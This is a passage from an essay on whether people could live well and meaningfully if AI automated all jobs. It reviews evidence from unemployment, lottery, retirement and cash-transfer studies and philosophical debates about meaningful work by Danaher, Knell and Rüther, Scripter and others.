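One day's work a week gave unemployed men about 60 per cent of the benefit of a full-time job and unemployed women about 80 per cent. For men who had not been looking for work, often because of illness, the gain from a few hours could be due to chance. Life satisfaction, by contrast, rose as much for unemployed men who worked a few hours as for those who worked a full week, but hardly rose for women unless they worked 20 to 24 hours.

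The eight-hour figure is imprecise because few people have such short jobs, and the true gain for unemployed men could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2 points. People who take very short jobs may also be the ones who are suited to them. *Shorter Working Week and Workers' Well-being and Mental Health*, which summarises several studies from the same project, reports that people often said they worked short hours because they wanted more freedom and autonomy.

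If the finding holds, it is good news for an economy where machines do most of the work. Kamerāde and colleagues propose sharing out the hours that remain. They calculate that if output per hour grows by 2.5 per cent a year and workers take the gain as free time, the working week could fall to four days within nine years with no loss of spending power. If people worked eight hours a week instead of 40, everyone could keep a job while machines took on four-fifths of the hours. But if no work needed a person, the only hours left to share would be in jobs that customers or governments chose to keep.

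Some studies that Kamerāde and colleagues cite suggest that insecure or poor-quality work is no better for mental health than unemployment.

### People with money and less work

If people needed work for more than its pay, we might expect those who become rich to keep working, or to regret it if they stopped. Lotteries offer a way to test this because chance decides who wins. In a 2017 study of Swedish lotteries, David Cesarini and colleagues found that for every million kronor won (then well over $100,000), winners earned on average only about 11,000 kronor less a year. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini later surveyed Swedish players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the gain had not faded after a decade, although the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

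The money clearly benefited the winners, and working a little less did not cancel that benefit. But most of them kept working, perhaps because they liked it or because the prize was too small to retire on. The Swedish studies are therefore better evidence about the effects of having money than about the effects of having no job.

Retirement is a better test, since it ends paid work altogether for most people. But illness makes some people retire, so retired people can be in worse health even if retirement is good for them. In 2018, Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov avoided this problem by using the ages at which Americans become eligible for pensions, which affect when people retire but don't directly affect their health. They found that retirement improved health, mental health and life satisfaction. Retirement may also weaken memory. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared the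 United States and European countries in 2010 and found that people in their early sixties did worse on memory tests where pension rules encouraged early retirement.

In the largest recent American cash trial, people who were given more freedom to work less worked only slightly less. The nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. According to results it reported in 2024, those who got the larger sum were about 2 percentage points less likely to have a job, worked about 1.3 hours less a week, and spent more time on leisure. Their stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement did not last.

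The trial is weak evidence that working less does no harm, because an hour or so a week is a very small change. The fading effect of the cash on happiness agrees with the refugee experiment, where cash also did little for mental health. Hussam and colleagues cite two reviews of cash programmes in poorer countries, which imply that a transfer the size of theirs would improve mental health by 0.01 to 0.12 standard deviations.

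Unemployed people may feel better day to day than they do about their lives as a whole. In 2010 Andreas Knabe and colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans how they had felt during each activity of the previous day. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and enjoyed similar activities less. But they spent more of the day on things people enjoy, while the employed spent much of it at work. Averaged over the day, the two groups felt about equally good. The lower life satisfaction of the unemployed doesn't seem to come from missing the pleasure of working.

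### Do people think their jobs are useful?

One of the benefits of work that Jahoda identified is a share in a larger purpose, which people are unlikely to get from a job they consider pointless. The anthropologist David Graeber argued in a 2013 essay, and in his 2018 book *Bullshit Jobs*, that a huge number of jobs are so pointless that even the people doing them cannot justify them. His examples included corporate lawyers, lobbyists and many administrators. He based his numbers largely on opinion polls, including a 2015 YouGov poll in Britain.

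Researchers have since tested the claim on larger surveys. Robert Dur and Max van Lent used answers from more than 100,000 workers in 47 countries, Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell used a European survey of working conditions, and Simon Walo used an American one. Their results differ a great deal:

| Survey | What workers judged | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain, 2015 | whether their job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | 37% |
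| Dur and van Lent, 47 countries, 1989–2015 | whether their job is useful to society | 8%, with another 17% unsure |
| Soffia and colleagues, Europe, 2015 | how often they feel they do useful work | 5% rarely or never |
| Walo, United States, 2015 | how often their work feels useful and good for society | 19% rarely or never |

Much of the difference probably comes from the wording of the questions. Graeber's figure is the highest partly because his poll set the highest standard, asking about a meaningful contribution to the world. A plumber may be sure that his work is useful and still hesitate to claim that much for it.

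The surveys also disagree about which jobs feel useless. Soffia and colleagues found that workers in the occupations Graeber singled out were not unusually likely to feel their work was useless. Cleaners and refuse collectors, whose work he considered plainly useful, were more likely than most to feel this way. Soffia and colleagues blame bad management and a lack of respect more than the work itself. Hussam and colleagues cite Soffia's finding that 94 per cent of workers in jobs sociologists have called useless or alienating regard their own work as meaningful. Walo's American data give Graeber more support. Even after allowing for working conditions, people in finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to call their jobs socially useless.

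Graeber was right that pointless jobs exist, but he greatly overestimated how common they are, at least by workers' own judgment. Workers can be wrong in both directions. A lobbyist, for example, may sincerely believe that he serves the public when he doesn't. But what people would lose without work depends partly on whether they feel useful, not only on whether they are, and most workers do feel useful.

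### Why today's unemployed are a poor guide to full automation

An unemployed person today lives among people who work. Her friends are busy during the day, strangers ask what she does, and the benefit office may require her to keep applying for jobs. If nobody had a job, none of this would happen, and being without work might do less harm.

Two European studies suggest that comparison does harm unemployed people. Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy if they lived in regions with high unemployment or if their partners were also out of work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans into retirement and reported in 2014 that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they retired. Their days had changed very little, since they were not working before or after, but nobody expected them to work any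 more. People who retired from a job showed no such increase.

Jahoda and colleagues similarly suspected that where only some people lost their jobs, despair might set in at a higher income than it did in Marienthal, because people compare themselves with those around them.

Yet Marienthal is also evidence that comparison cannot be the whole explanation, since most of the village was out of work together and the men still drifted through their days. In the refugee camp, too, having no job was normal, as only 11 per cent of the refugees in the study had worked in the previous month, and a job still helped. The counterargument is that both groups had already learned to value work, and neither place had raised a generation that never expected to work. The weavers remembered the mill, and the refugee men had grown up expecting to provide for a family.

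Even the need for a time structure might be partly learned. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* explains Jahoda's view that people in modern societies live by timetables from kindergarten onwards and become so used to them that they can't organise their own time when the timetable stops. Children in a society without jobs might learn to organise their own time, or they might grow up with less structure and feel the lack of it without knowing the cause.

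Full automation could be worse than unemployment in other ways. An unemployed accountant can hope to work as an accountant again, and in the meantime she can keep the books for a local charity, knowing that it needs her. If machines did all such work better, she would lose that hope and perhaps also the feeling of being needed. In Marienthal, Jahoda and colleagues held an essay competition for young people about their future. The five apprentices who entered described careers step by step. The other ten wrote about socialism or world revolution and had no plans of their own. Fifteen essays are weak evidence, but having an occupation to look forward to may matter even before one has it.

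The question therefore needs separate answers for the transition and the eventual result. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, distinguishes a mature society without work from a transition in which many people have lost their jobs while a large part of the population still works. Unemployment research is quite a good guide to the transition, when stigma and old habits would persist and incomes might be uncertain, but a much weaker guide to the society that follows.

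### What leisured classes could add

Aristocrats and heirs are closer to people in a fully automated society in one respect, because many never expected to work for a living and had no reason to be ashamed of it. The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that not having to work was a mark of status among the rich. If a landowner in 1800 lost no respect by being idle, then the shame of unemployment comes from a convention that can change. Diaries and letters could show whether such people had the empty hours found in Marienthal or filled their time with hunting, politics and music. Apathy across many of these families, despite their money and respect, would be strong evidence that people need something like a job.

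Finding that leisured people lived well would prove less. Many of them had duties that resembled jobs, such as running an estate or commanding a regiment, and other people's labour supported all of them. Idleness also gave them status because most people could not afford it, and it would not do so if everyone were idle. The surviving letters come mainly from those who wrote well and had something to write about.

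They had also been brought up for that life. *What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people have to learn early how to use free time well, and that most adults who lose their jobs to AI will have missed the chance. The essay bases this partly on research linking adults' reading habits to attitudes they had formed by late adolescence, which falls well short of showing that a 45-year-old can't learn to enjoy retirement. Many retired people evidently do learn, but they can feel that they earned their rest through a career, and someone who had never been needed for any work could not.

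## Can a life without a job be as meaningful?

Living a meaningful life is different from feeling well. A nurse may be tired and anxious through most of a career she is right to be proud of, and someone else may be content for forty years without doing anything he considers worthwhile. Meaningful work is worth doing for more than its pay, but philosophers disagree about what makes it so. The economist Daniel Susskind complains in *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) that people define and use the word "meaning" inconsistently. The definition matters because what a person loses with her job depends on what made it meaningful.

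### Three accounts of meaningful work

Suppose a machine now does a heart nurse's work better than she did. It gives the drugs, dresses the wounds and detects sooner when a patient is getting worse. The hospital has let her go, and the state pays her old salary for life. Since she doesn't need the money, the only question left is whether her life can be as meaningful without the job. *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), by the philosopher John Danaher, likewise separates the question of meaning from that of how a society shares the gains from automation.

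On a subjective account, work is meaningful if it feels worthwhile to the person doing it. The nurse has lost nothing if she comes to enjoy her garden as much as she enjoyed the ward, but she has lost something if she still misses the ward, even though her patients are better off. The philosopher Richard Taylor defended such a view in 1970. In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a rock up a hill forever, and it always rolls back down. Taylor argued that if the gods also gave Sisyphus a strong desire to roll rocks, his life would be meaningful. By the same reasoning, a drug that made people love doing nothing would give meaning to a life without work, which is hard to believe.

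On an objective account, work is meaningful if it does good or develops the worker's abilities, however she feels about it. Suppose the nurse gives 10,000 doses of medicine a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong, while the machine gets one in 100,000 wrong. If she took the machine's place, her patients would suffer ten errors a year instead of one every ten years. Her nursing did a great deal of good when the alternative was no nurse, but now it would do harm. She could still develop her abilities by practising on dummies, but that was not the main purpose of her career.

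Susan Wolf combines the two accounts in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010). She argues that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it. On this view, copying out *War and Peace* by hand doesn't provide meaning even to someone who loves doing it, because it isn't valuable. Nor does a surgeon get meaning from her valuable work if her patients bore her. The nurse still loves nursing, and her patients' health is as valuable as ever, but she can no longer do anything to improve it. By Wolf's account she has lost a source of meaning, even if she feels no different and her patients do better than before. She could find another in something valuable that she loves and can affect. Danaher and many of his critics start from an account like Wolf's.

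### Excellence, contribution, community and recognition

Jobs can also combine several goods. Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, identify four besides pay:

- excellence, which includes both developing a skill and producing something good with it
- social contribution
- community, meaning the experience of doing things together with people on fairly free and equal terms
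- recognition, which Gheaus describes in a blog post, *On what we should get out of work (other than money!)*, as the respect of friends, acquaintances and even strangers.

People can have some of these goods without the others. A lonely gravedigger does something essential but may get no company, respect or sense of excellence from it. The young Karl Marx struggled with difficult ideas alone, with little recognition and without knowing whether they would help anyone. Some bankers before the crash of 2008 had skill, colleagues and status, but their work was useless or destructive.

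Gheaus and Herzog think jobs are an especially important place to find these goods, mainly because jobs take up so much time. Becoming excellent at something takes years of effort, and someone with a full-time job and small children has little time for it outside work. This is a good reason to care about the quality of jobs today, but not to keep jobs once nobody needs one. With her days free, the nurse could become a fine cellist, play in an amateur orchestra and win the respect of her town.

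Contribution is harder to replace. The orchestra contributes something only if people would rather hear it than the alternatives, and if machines supply whatever people need, much of what an amateur could offer is unnecessary. So the nurse might recover the other three goods but not contribution, which mattered most to her.

### Danaher's argument from achievement

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful. An achievement gap is the loss of chances to achieve things oneself when machines produce the results. Danaher's wider argument about a society without jobs has four steps:

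1. Achievement is an important source of meaning.
2. To achieve something, a person has to bring about a valuable result through her own voluntary effort.
3. Machines that could do all paid work would also bring about most valuable results, or make them too easy to count as achievements.
4. If people let machines do all of this, they would therefore lose an important source of meaning, in their free time as well as at work.

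Danaher doesn't claim that a life without achievement is meaningless. Sitting with a dying friend is meaningful even though it achieves nothing, but achievements could matter too. A stronger objection to his argument is that achievements may get their meaning from something larger. On this view, getting a patient home after a heart attack mattered because the nurse was caring for the sick, which is never finished. She would then need a part in that care, and she might keep one by visiting patients and finding out what they want, even if the machine deserved all the credit for their recovery.

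People can also contribute more or less to a result. Danaher and Nyholm compare workers who maintain machines with a musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't play in it. They also discuss AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves its designers did not work out. But building such a program was a great achievement, so automation can create achievements as well as remove them. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, in which some achievement gaps appear, from a strong version, in which chances for achievement fall overall. AlphaGo supports only the weak version. The strong version is much more plausible if machines also design the machines.

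The most contentious step is from automating jobs to automating everything else. Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, calls naive the common hope that machines will take over the drudgery and leave everyone free for science, art and good works. He argues that nobody can steer automation so precisely, and that machines good enough to replace most workers would probably also be good at scientific discovery and at relieving suffering. AI has already solved some open problems in mathematics, which supports his point about discovery.

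Even so, people can still achieve some things that machines can already do. Although a helicopter landed on the summit of Everest in 2005, climbing the mountain on foot is still an achievement, because each climber can do it for herself. But a patient's infection can be cured only once, and humanity needs to discover a cure for a disease only once, so if a machine does either first, no person can. Danaher's argument is therefore strong for results that other people need but weak for feats that people perform for their own sake.

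### A life of games

Danaher once hoped that people could keep achieving things by merging with their technology. He later decided that this was too uncertain and that, if it worked, it might draw people back into the jobs he wants them to escape. He now proposes that they withdraw into a life of games, with plenty of time for family and friends.

Danaher takes his definition of a game from Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), in which a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, wants the ball in the hole but agrees to hit it there with a club when she could carry it over and drop it in. Danaher adds that games must be trivial, meaning that winning serves no larger purpose. Chess, hill running and making furniture that nobody needs would all qualify. They can also be part of what Danaher calls "virtual" worlds, which are worlds with low stakes,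 whether or not a computer generates them.

Danaher argues that people could flourish without jobs in the way craftspeople do. A master chess player or blacksmith spends years perfecting a skill and loves it for its own sake. Danaher agrees with the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre that virtues such as courage make sense only within a particular activity, and argues that games can be one. A furniture maker without customers would never have to cut corners to make a profit. She would also be freer, since nobody could use her need for money to make her do what they wanted.

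Danaher may underestimate how much a craft depends on people using what it makes. A joiner learns that her chair is bad when somebody sits on it and it wobbles. Chess players can learn their mistakes from the rules and their opponents, but a craft that no longer served anyone would need some other test, such as competitions, and competitors might soon care more about winning than about making good chairs. Danaher accepts that the desire for fame would distort people's activities as money does now, but he answers that removing one of the two pressures would still be an improvement.

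Critics also say that leaving science and charity to machines would make human life poorer. Danaher replies that people may have a duty to stand aside if machines do such work better, just as it would be wrong to insist on driving if self-driving cars were much safer. The nurse with ten errors a year probably has this duty, but her life could still be less meaningful after she leaves the ward.

### Knell and Rüther's alternative

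The philosophers Knell and Rüther object that games do not close the achievement gap. Winning a trivial game produces nothing of value, so by Danaher's own definition it cannot be a meaningful achievement. Games may make people happy, skilful and brave, but Knell and Rüther regard well-being as a separate good from meaning. Danaher partly concedes the objection and says that people would have to accept the loss.

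To support the objection, they imagine that the gods let Sisyphus's rock roll down a million times and then stay at the top. He now has a goal he can reach and an enormous artificial obstacle, as in a game, but his labour hardly seems more meaningful. However, Sisyphus is a prisoner, and Suits's definition of a game requires players to accept the obstacles willingly, so the example is less convincing than it looks. Many people would find meaning in the life of a mountaineer who chose to climb the world's 14 highest peaks, even though he would leave the peaks as he found them.

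A person might instead find meaning in *trying* to do good, whether or not she succeeds. Knell and Rüther reply that nobody can rationally try to do something she knows she cannot do, a problem they call a "striving gap". If machines always find the cure first, a chemist who understands this cannot seriously set out to find it.

Knell and Rüther expect care, therapy and teaching to remain human work, because machines as we know them have no feelings. They suggest that a society made rich by automation could expand these services and divide the work into small part-time jobs, so that everyone could do some good. In the rest of their time, people could find meaning in understanding what others have made or discovered, for example by studying physics or listening closely to a symphony. Wolf and others hold that merely taking in works of art is not enough for meaning. Knell and Rüther answer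 that understanding a difficult theory takes effort, and that most people already find it more meaningful to study a subject than to play trivial games.

The proposal fits the British finding that working one day a week gave unemployed people much of the mental-health benefit of a full-time job. But the caring jobs depend on patients and pupils still wanting a human being, or on machines never developing feelings. Knell and Rüther also admit that people with little talent for caring and little interest in art or science would have less access to meaning than everyone else. This group might include a truck driver who was good at his job and proud of it. They hope better education would partly correct the inequality.

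### Does meaning depend on being needed?

A person could have plenty of achievements and still feel that nobody needed her. Restrepo ends his paper on wages with this worry, writing that work "gave people the sense that they would be missed". If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but Restrepo expects that they would not be missed once there is AGI and enough compute.

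His model shows how people's work could matter less to total output even if they produce as much as ever. Suppose again that it would take 100 units of compute to replace all workers, and that each unit produces $1 of output. If half the workers stop, output falls by the $50 they were producing. With 100 units of machine compute, total output is $200, so it falls by a quarter. With 100,000 units, it falls by 0.05 per cent.

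If meaning depended on how much good a person did, AGI would not make these workers' jobs less meaningful. But it would change who benefited from their work. Suppose a music teacher in this economy gave up her job. Some compute would move to her pupils, who would go on learning, and the loss would be whatever that compute had been doing before, which might be quite unimportant. Her teaching is useful because it frees that compute for other work, even though her own pupils don't need her.

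Meaning also doesn't seem to require being irreplaceable. If a nurse had become an architect instead, the hospital would have hired another nurse, and her patients would have recovered about as often, but nobody would conclude that her career was meaningless. She helped provide care that people needed and could not have got if all the nurses had stopped working. Full automation in Restrepo's sense, with machines actually doing all the essential work, would remove that shared importance too.

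In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei says a task isn't meaningless just because an AI could do it better. He points out that hardly anyone is the world's best at something, and that few people seem to mind. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks meaning requires being the best, but a weaker one to Restrepo. The second-best heart surgeon in a city saves lives because the best one can operate on only one patient at a time, while an AI surgeon could, with enough compute and robots, operate on everyone. Amodei acknowledges that people can now contribute through comparative advantage without being the best, but he thinks that meaning comes mostly from relationships and that people enjoy many activities with no economic value.

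People can also want to be needed for the wrong reason. When the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, vaccinators were no longer needed to fight it. One who wished the disease back to keep fighting it would have cared more about her own role than about her patients. The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in *Good Work* that many people want to spend some of their time actively doing good for others, and that in most cases people want work only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. A hospital worker who wants this has mixed reasons to welcome a machine that takes over her job, because it gives her patients what she wanted for them but takes away her part in providing it. If AI did every job, she also couldn't move on to another one, as the vaccinators could move on to other diseases.

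Some people would still be needed in ways that machines could not replace. A girl in a school play wants her father in the audience, and a more attentive spectator would be no substitute. So people with close families and friends would keep much of the meaning that comes from being needed. People who live alone would lose more of it, because a job can make a person matter to strangers.

### Jobs as an obstacle to a good life

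Post-work writers think jobs make a meaningful life harder, because they take up the time and energy that people need to live well. Bertrand Russell argued in *In Praise of Idleness* that four hours of work a day would be enough, and that leisure had produced most of civilisation. The anarchist Bob Black wanted to abolish work and replace it with play. Danaher finds Russell's version elitist, since it still judges free time by what people produce in it. Danaher would rather let people do whatever they most want.

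Danaher accepts that many workers like their jobs, and he doesn't dismiss them as victims of propaganda, but he objects to the system in which they work. He argues that taking a job is usually sensible for each person, but when everyone competes for jobs, employers gain power over workers, employment becomes less secure and work spreads into people's evenings. Much of this supports shorter hours and better labour laws. The case for having no jobs at all also depends on his second claim, that people could live better without them, and the evidence for that is weaker. He cites basic-income trials in which people did not become idle, but the participants still lived in societies where most adults worked.

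In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, an essay about a future in which AI turns out surprisingly well, Chapman (2026) argues that work is meaningful only for a minority. He says many people like the company at work but not the work itself, and suggests that they could have the company without the tedium in something like a much-improved village. He expects old meanings to fade and new ones to replace them, as has always happened. Chapman gives no figures for the minority. Most workers in the surveys of "useless" jobs considered their work useful, but this doesn't refute him, because a useful job can still feel tedious.

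The philosopher Michael Cholbi questions whether people's desire for work shows that work is good for them. In a 2018 paper, he suggests that this desire is an adaptive preference, one that people form because their circumstances offer little else. If a society gives income, company and respect mainly to people with jobs, its members may come to want a job for its own sake. The Rohingya refugees who gave up money to keep working had almost nothing else to do, so their choice fits Cholbi's view as well as it fits the view that people need work.

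But a desire can have such an origin and still be a good one. A girl who grows up in a remote village with a piano and no television may come to love music because there is little else to do, but that doesn't make her love of music a mistake. Cholbi's argument weakens one piece of evidence for the value of work, that people say they want it, but doesn't show that they would be better off without work.

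### Purposes when effort is unnecessary

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme future, in which technology has solved every practical problem. Losing jobs would then be the smaller problem, because many leisure activities would lose their point too. People who run partly to stay fit could take a pill instead, and an AI that knew their taste would choose a better sofa than they would after a Saturday of shopping. Bostrom even wonders whether parents would still have a reason to bring up their children themselves if a machine could do it better.

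He thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences, and activities they enjoyed for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as players do when they take up a game. Other purposes wouldn't need to be invented, because they would come from what people want from one another. If a grandfather wants a scarf that his granddaughter knitted herself, she has a reason to learn to knit, however well machines can do it. The same goes for keeping a promise, or continuing a tradition whose point is that the members of a community do it themselves.

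Purposes of this kind partly address Danaher's achievement gap, because they make the person's own effort part of the result. They are also fragile, because the grandfather's wish gives his granddaughter a purpose only if he sincerely cares who knitted the scarf. If he made up the wish to keep her busy and she finds out, she will probably stop knitting.

John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, stresses the value of taking part in something as well as getting good results from it. In a 2022 essay that Scripter quotes, he asks whether the benefits of automation could compensate people for losing their jobs. His answer depends partly on whether art, friendship, play or religion could soon replace the "participatory self-fulfillment" of work for the vast majority of those people.

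It is uncertain whether play can replace work. A chess player who gets bored can stop, or change the rules if her opponent agrees, whereas the nurse could not change what her patients needed. That constraint makes an activity serious for some people and a job oppressive for others. Tasioulas also says a philosophical proof that substitutes exist is not enough, because most people would have to be able to take them up within their own lifetimes.

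### Scripter's argument about the transition

Susskind argues that the link between work and meaning depends on circumstances. Some people find meaning in their jobs because that is where they spend their time, and in a society without jobs they might find it in whatever they did instead. Scripter agrees but argues that this is little comfort during the transition, while society still revolves around work. If meaning depends on circumstances, then for people alive now it depends partly on having grown up in such a society.

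Other philosophers whom Scripter cites point out that people also depend on employers for the means to do good on a large scale. A nurse without a hospital has her skills but no drugs, equipment or patients. Jobs also supply many of the ideals by which people judge their lives. Santiago Mejia compares losing these ideals to what happened to the Crow, a Native American people whose idea of a good life centred on hunting buffalo and fighting rival tribes. Their chief Plenty Coups said that after they moved to a reservation and the buffalo were gone, "nothing happened". The comparison is extreme, since the Crow also lost their land and independence, and a society with AGI would be richer than before.

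The rest of the difficulty comes from the person's own history. Scripter draws on theories in which meaning comes from commitments that people build up over years, such as Bernard Williams's idea of "ground projects", the undertakings that give someone a reason to go on living. Even a better source of meaning may be of no use to someone who has built their life around other commitments, which Scripter calls the accessibility problem. A designer who loses her career at 55 may know that music is worthwhile but have no training or interest in it.

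He also introduces two terms for the losses. A "meaning whack" is the sudden loss of a source of meaning, and a "meaning wipe" is the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or a role. A trucker who retires suffers at most a whack, because he can still meet old colleagues at truck stops and advise young drivers. If self-driving trucks replaced all drivers within a few years, he would also suffer a wipe, because nobody would need his advice, and a basic income that replaced his wages would not restore his role.

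Scripter makes a good case that some people would suffer a real loss, but doesn't establish how many, or whether their losses would outweigh the gains to people who disliked their jobs. Scripter acknowledges that plenty of jobs are not meaningful and that some people would adapt easily. The harm also depends on how quickly jobs disappear. If occupations shrank only as their members retired, few people would lose a role they had built their lives around. So far American employers have mostly kept their existing staff and hired fewer young people, which spares the workers with the longest commitments but keeps newcomers from forming such commitments. The philosopher Harvey Lederman points out, in an essay Scripter cites, that later generations might have nothing to grieve for.

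### Which disagreements concern facts and which concern values

Some of these disputes are about what would happen, and evidence could in principle settle them. Others would remain even if everyone agreed on what would happen:

| Question | Facts or values? | Who disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Would machines take over science and good works along with jobs? | Facts | Danaher and more hopeful post-work writers |
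| Could most people who lose their jobs find other purposes within their lifetimes? | Facts | Scripter and those who point to other sources of meaning |
| Do people want work only because they have few alternatives? | Mostly facts | Cholbi and defenders of work |
| Can a trivial achievement make a life meaningful? | Values | Knell and Rüther, and admirers of mountaineers |
| Does it matter who brings about a good result, if the result is the same? | Values | Danaher, and anyone who cares only about the patients |
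| Can large gains for later generations justify the loss of meaning in this one? | Values, though the size of the gains and losses is a matter of fact | Supporters and opponents of rapid automation |

Danaher and his critics Knell and Rüther could agree about every fact in the table and still disagree about games. Susskind and Scripter, by contrast, agree that meaning depends on circumstances, so they disagree mostly about how fast jobs will disappear and how well people will adapt.

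Even if a society had lived without jobs for a century, asking its members whether their lives were meaningful would not fully settle the question. If they said yes, that would be enough on a subjective account, but on an objective account it would also matter what they had done with their lives. Cholbi's argument would apply to them too, since people who had never had the chance to do necessary work might have learned not to want it.

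## Must society answer these questions before it automates all jobs?

Several economists and heads of AI companies say that people are moving towards full automation without knowing how they would live afterwards. The case for settling questions about income and political power before machines take over all work is much stronger than the case for first settling questions about meaning, such as what work is for.

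### Who says that answers are missing

John Maynard Keynes raised the problem in "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930). He predicted that within a century people in the richer countries would be four to eight times as well off. They would then face what he called mankind's permanent problem of how to use their freedom from pressing economic cares. He expected them to handle it badly at first. Without the struggle for subsistence, he wrote, "mankind will be deprived of its traditional purpose" (quoted in Exile Lifestyle's *A Solved Problem*).

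Keynes suggested a 15-hour week partly to put the problem off, by sharing the remaining work among everyone. But even Germans work 30 hours or more, as Cowen (2026) points out in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind. People instead took much of their new free time as longer retirements. Keynes was about right on income, but most adults under 60 have never had to face the problem he described.

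Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects society to face these questions soon. In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he writes that AGI is probably only a few years away. He asks what values people will want to live by, "what will meaning and purpose be", and what economic models would help everyone thrive. He says technologists should not resolve these questions alone and that every part of society should help to answer them. Most of the essay proposes a standards body to test the most capable AI models, including how many days before release companies should hand them over. It has no comparable plan for answering the questions about purpose.

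Dario Amodei thinks the missing answers are mainly economic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects AI to eventually become so cheap and effective that the present economic system will no longer make sense, and he calls for a "broader societal conversation" about what should replace it. He mentions a large basic income, and an economy in which AI systems decide what to reward and distribute resources to people accordingly. He doesn't endorse either and suspects that nobody has yet imagined the right arrangement. Amodei finds the economic problem harder than the problem of meaning, but Hassabis apparently thinks the reverse. According to Stellar Moments' summary of a 2026 Davos panel, he said that distribution may be easier to solve than purpose.

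Frey (2026), an essay by the economist who helped estimate accountants' risk of automation in 2013, gives a reason to side with Hassabis. A government can redistribute income, but it can't easily redistribute the structure, status and sense of belonging that people get from jobs. Frey adds that AI could take away a person's role just by being adequate and cheaper. It could also weaken other sources of meaning, for example if undemanding AI companions replace friends who sometimes need help moving house.

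Frey doubts that free time alone would bring back the close communities of the past, which depended on conditions such as low mobility, religion and obligations to relatives. These conditions were often constraining and sometimes oppressive. He wants societies to build "meaning infrastructure", institutions where people find roles and recognition. Members who turn up reliably would get a say, and those who teach others would gain status. Unions, churches and civic associations once provided much of this, but they took a long time to build.

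His evidence is weaker than his proposal. He points to Sweden, which has a generous welfare state and very satisfied citizens, but also many people living alone and young adults who report less meaning than older ones. Most Swedish adults have jobs, so the country can't show what happens when work disappears. Youth unemployment there is also high, so a lack of jobs may be one reason young adults report less meaning. The example does show that prosperity and good public services don't guarantee a sense of purpose.

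### Testing the argument for answering first

None of these writers says that automation should wait for the answers. The think tank RethinkX comes closer, since RethinkX's *Myth* (2026) argues that society cannot leave the question of meaning to the last minute. Someone who wanted to go further could reason like this:

1. How far automation goes is partly a choice.
2. To choose well, a society needs a view of what work is for.
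3. People have not settled on such a view.
4. So society cannot yet choose well.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because the recipe for building it is simple and, if anyone stopped, a rival would soon carry on. If he is right, no single country can decide that machines able to do every job will never exist. But it can still decide how to use them, for example by keeping its judges human. Amodei also says that AI companies have some room to steer customers towards doing more work with the same staff rather than the same work with fewer people, though he expects the market to produce both in the end.

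A society also rarely makes such a choice all at once. A hospital manager buys a scheduling system, a patient books the cheaper appointment, and a shop doesn't replace a cashier who retires. Millions of such decisions could add up to full automation without anyone considering whether they wanted it. In ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has this problem in mind when he asks for "collective, democratic choices" in place of market forces. So a society can choose how far automation goes only if its people have institutions to make that choice.

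It is less clear that choosing well requires a view of what work is for. Suppose a man hates his job cleaning the inside of chemical tanks and would get the same income if a robot took over. Someone who thinks work matters because it feels worthwhile will want the robot, and so will someone who thinks it matters because it does good, provided the tanks end up equally clean. They can agree on this case without first agreeing on why work matters. But they might well disagree about replacing every nurse in the country, since that decision depends on whether it matters who does the caring.

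Many choices also don't have to be made collectively. A country with freedom of religion doesn't need a common view about God, and people can retire at 50 or 80 without a common view about work. A society needs a shared view only where rival views would lead to different decisions and everyone must live with the same one.

People have not settled on a shared view of work. Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, describes mainstream economists who see work as meaningful and hope for a "work-full" future in which technology complements labour. Post-work writers see work under capitalism as meaningless and want full automation. The two groups disagree about policy largely because they disagree about work, so better forecasts would not end the dispute.

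Some traditions have long had answers. In *Laborem exercens*, his 1981 papal letter on human work, John Paul II called unemployment an evil in all cases. He also warned that technology can become almost an enemy to workers when it takes their place and leaves them without satisfaction or responsibility. He writes in *Neither Cog, Nor Instrument*, a published selection from the letter, that work is "for man" and not man "for work", so its worth depends first on the person who does it. A Catholic who accepts all this has good reason to oppose full automation, even if the state pays people without jobs generously.

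The principle still leaves hard cases open. If work exists for the sake of people, a robot that cleans chemical tanks may serve them better than the job did. John Paul II also considered the matter open, since he wrote that modern conditions call for discovering "new meanings of human work". And an answer that satisfies Catholics doesn't settle what a country should do if many of its citizens are not Catholic.

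If disagreement about work prevents society from choosing well, that applies to keeping jobs as well as automating them. A government that bans warehouse robots because work is good for people also relies on a view that many of its citizens reject. Disagreement is therefore a reason to wait only if automation is harder to undo than delay.

### Does justice require access to work?

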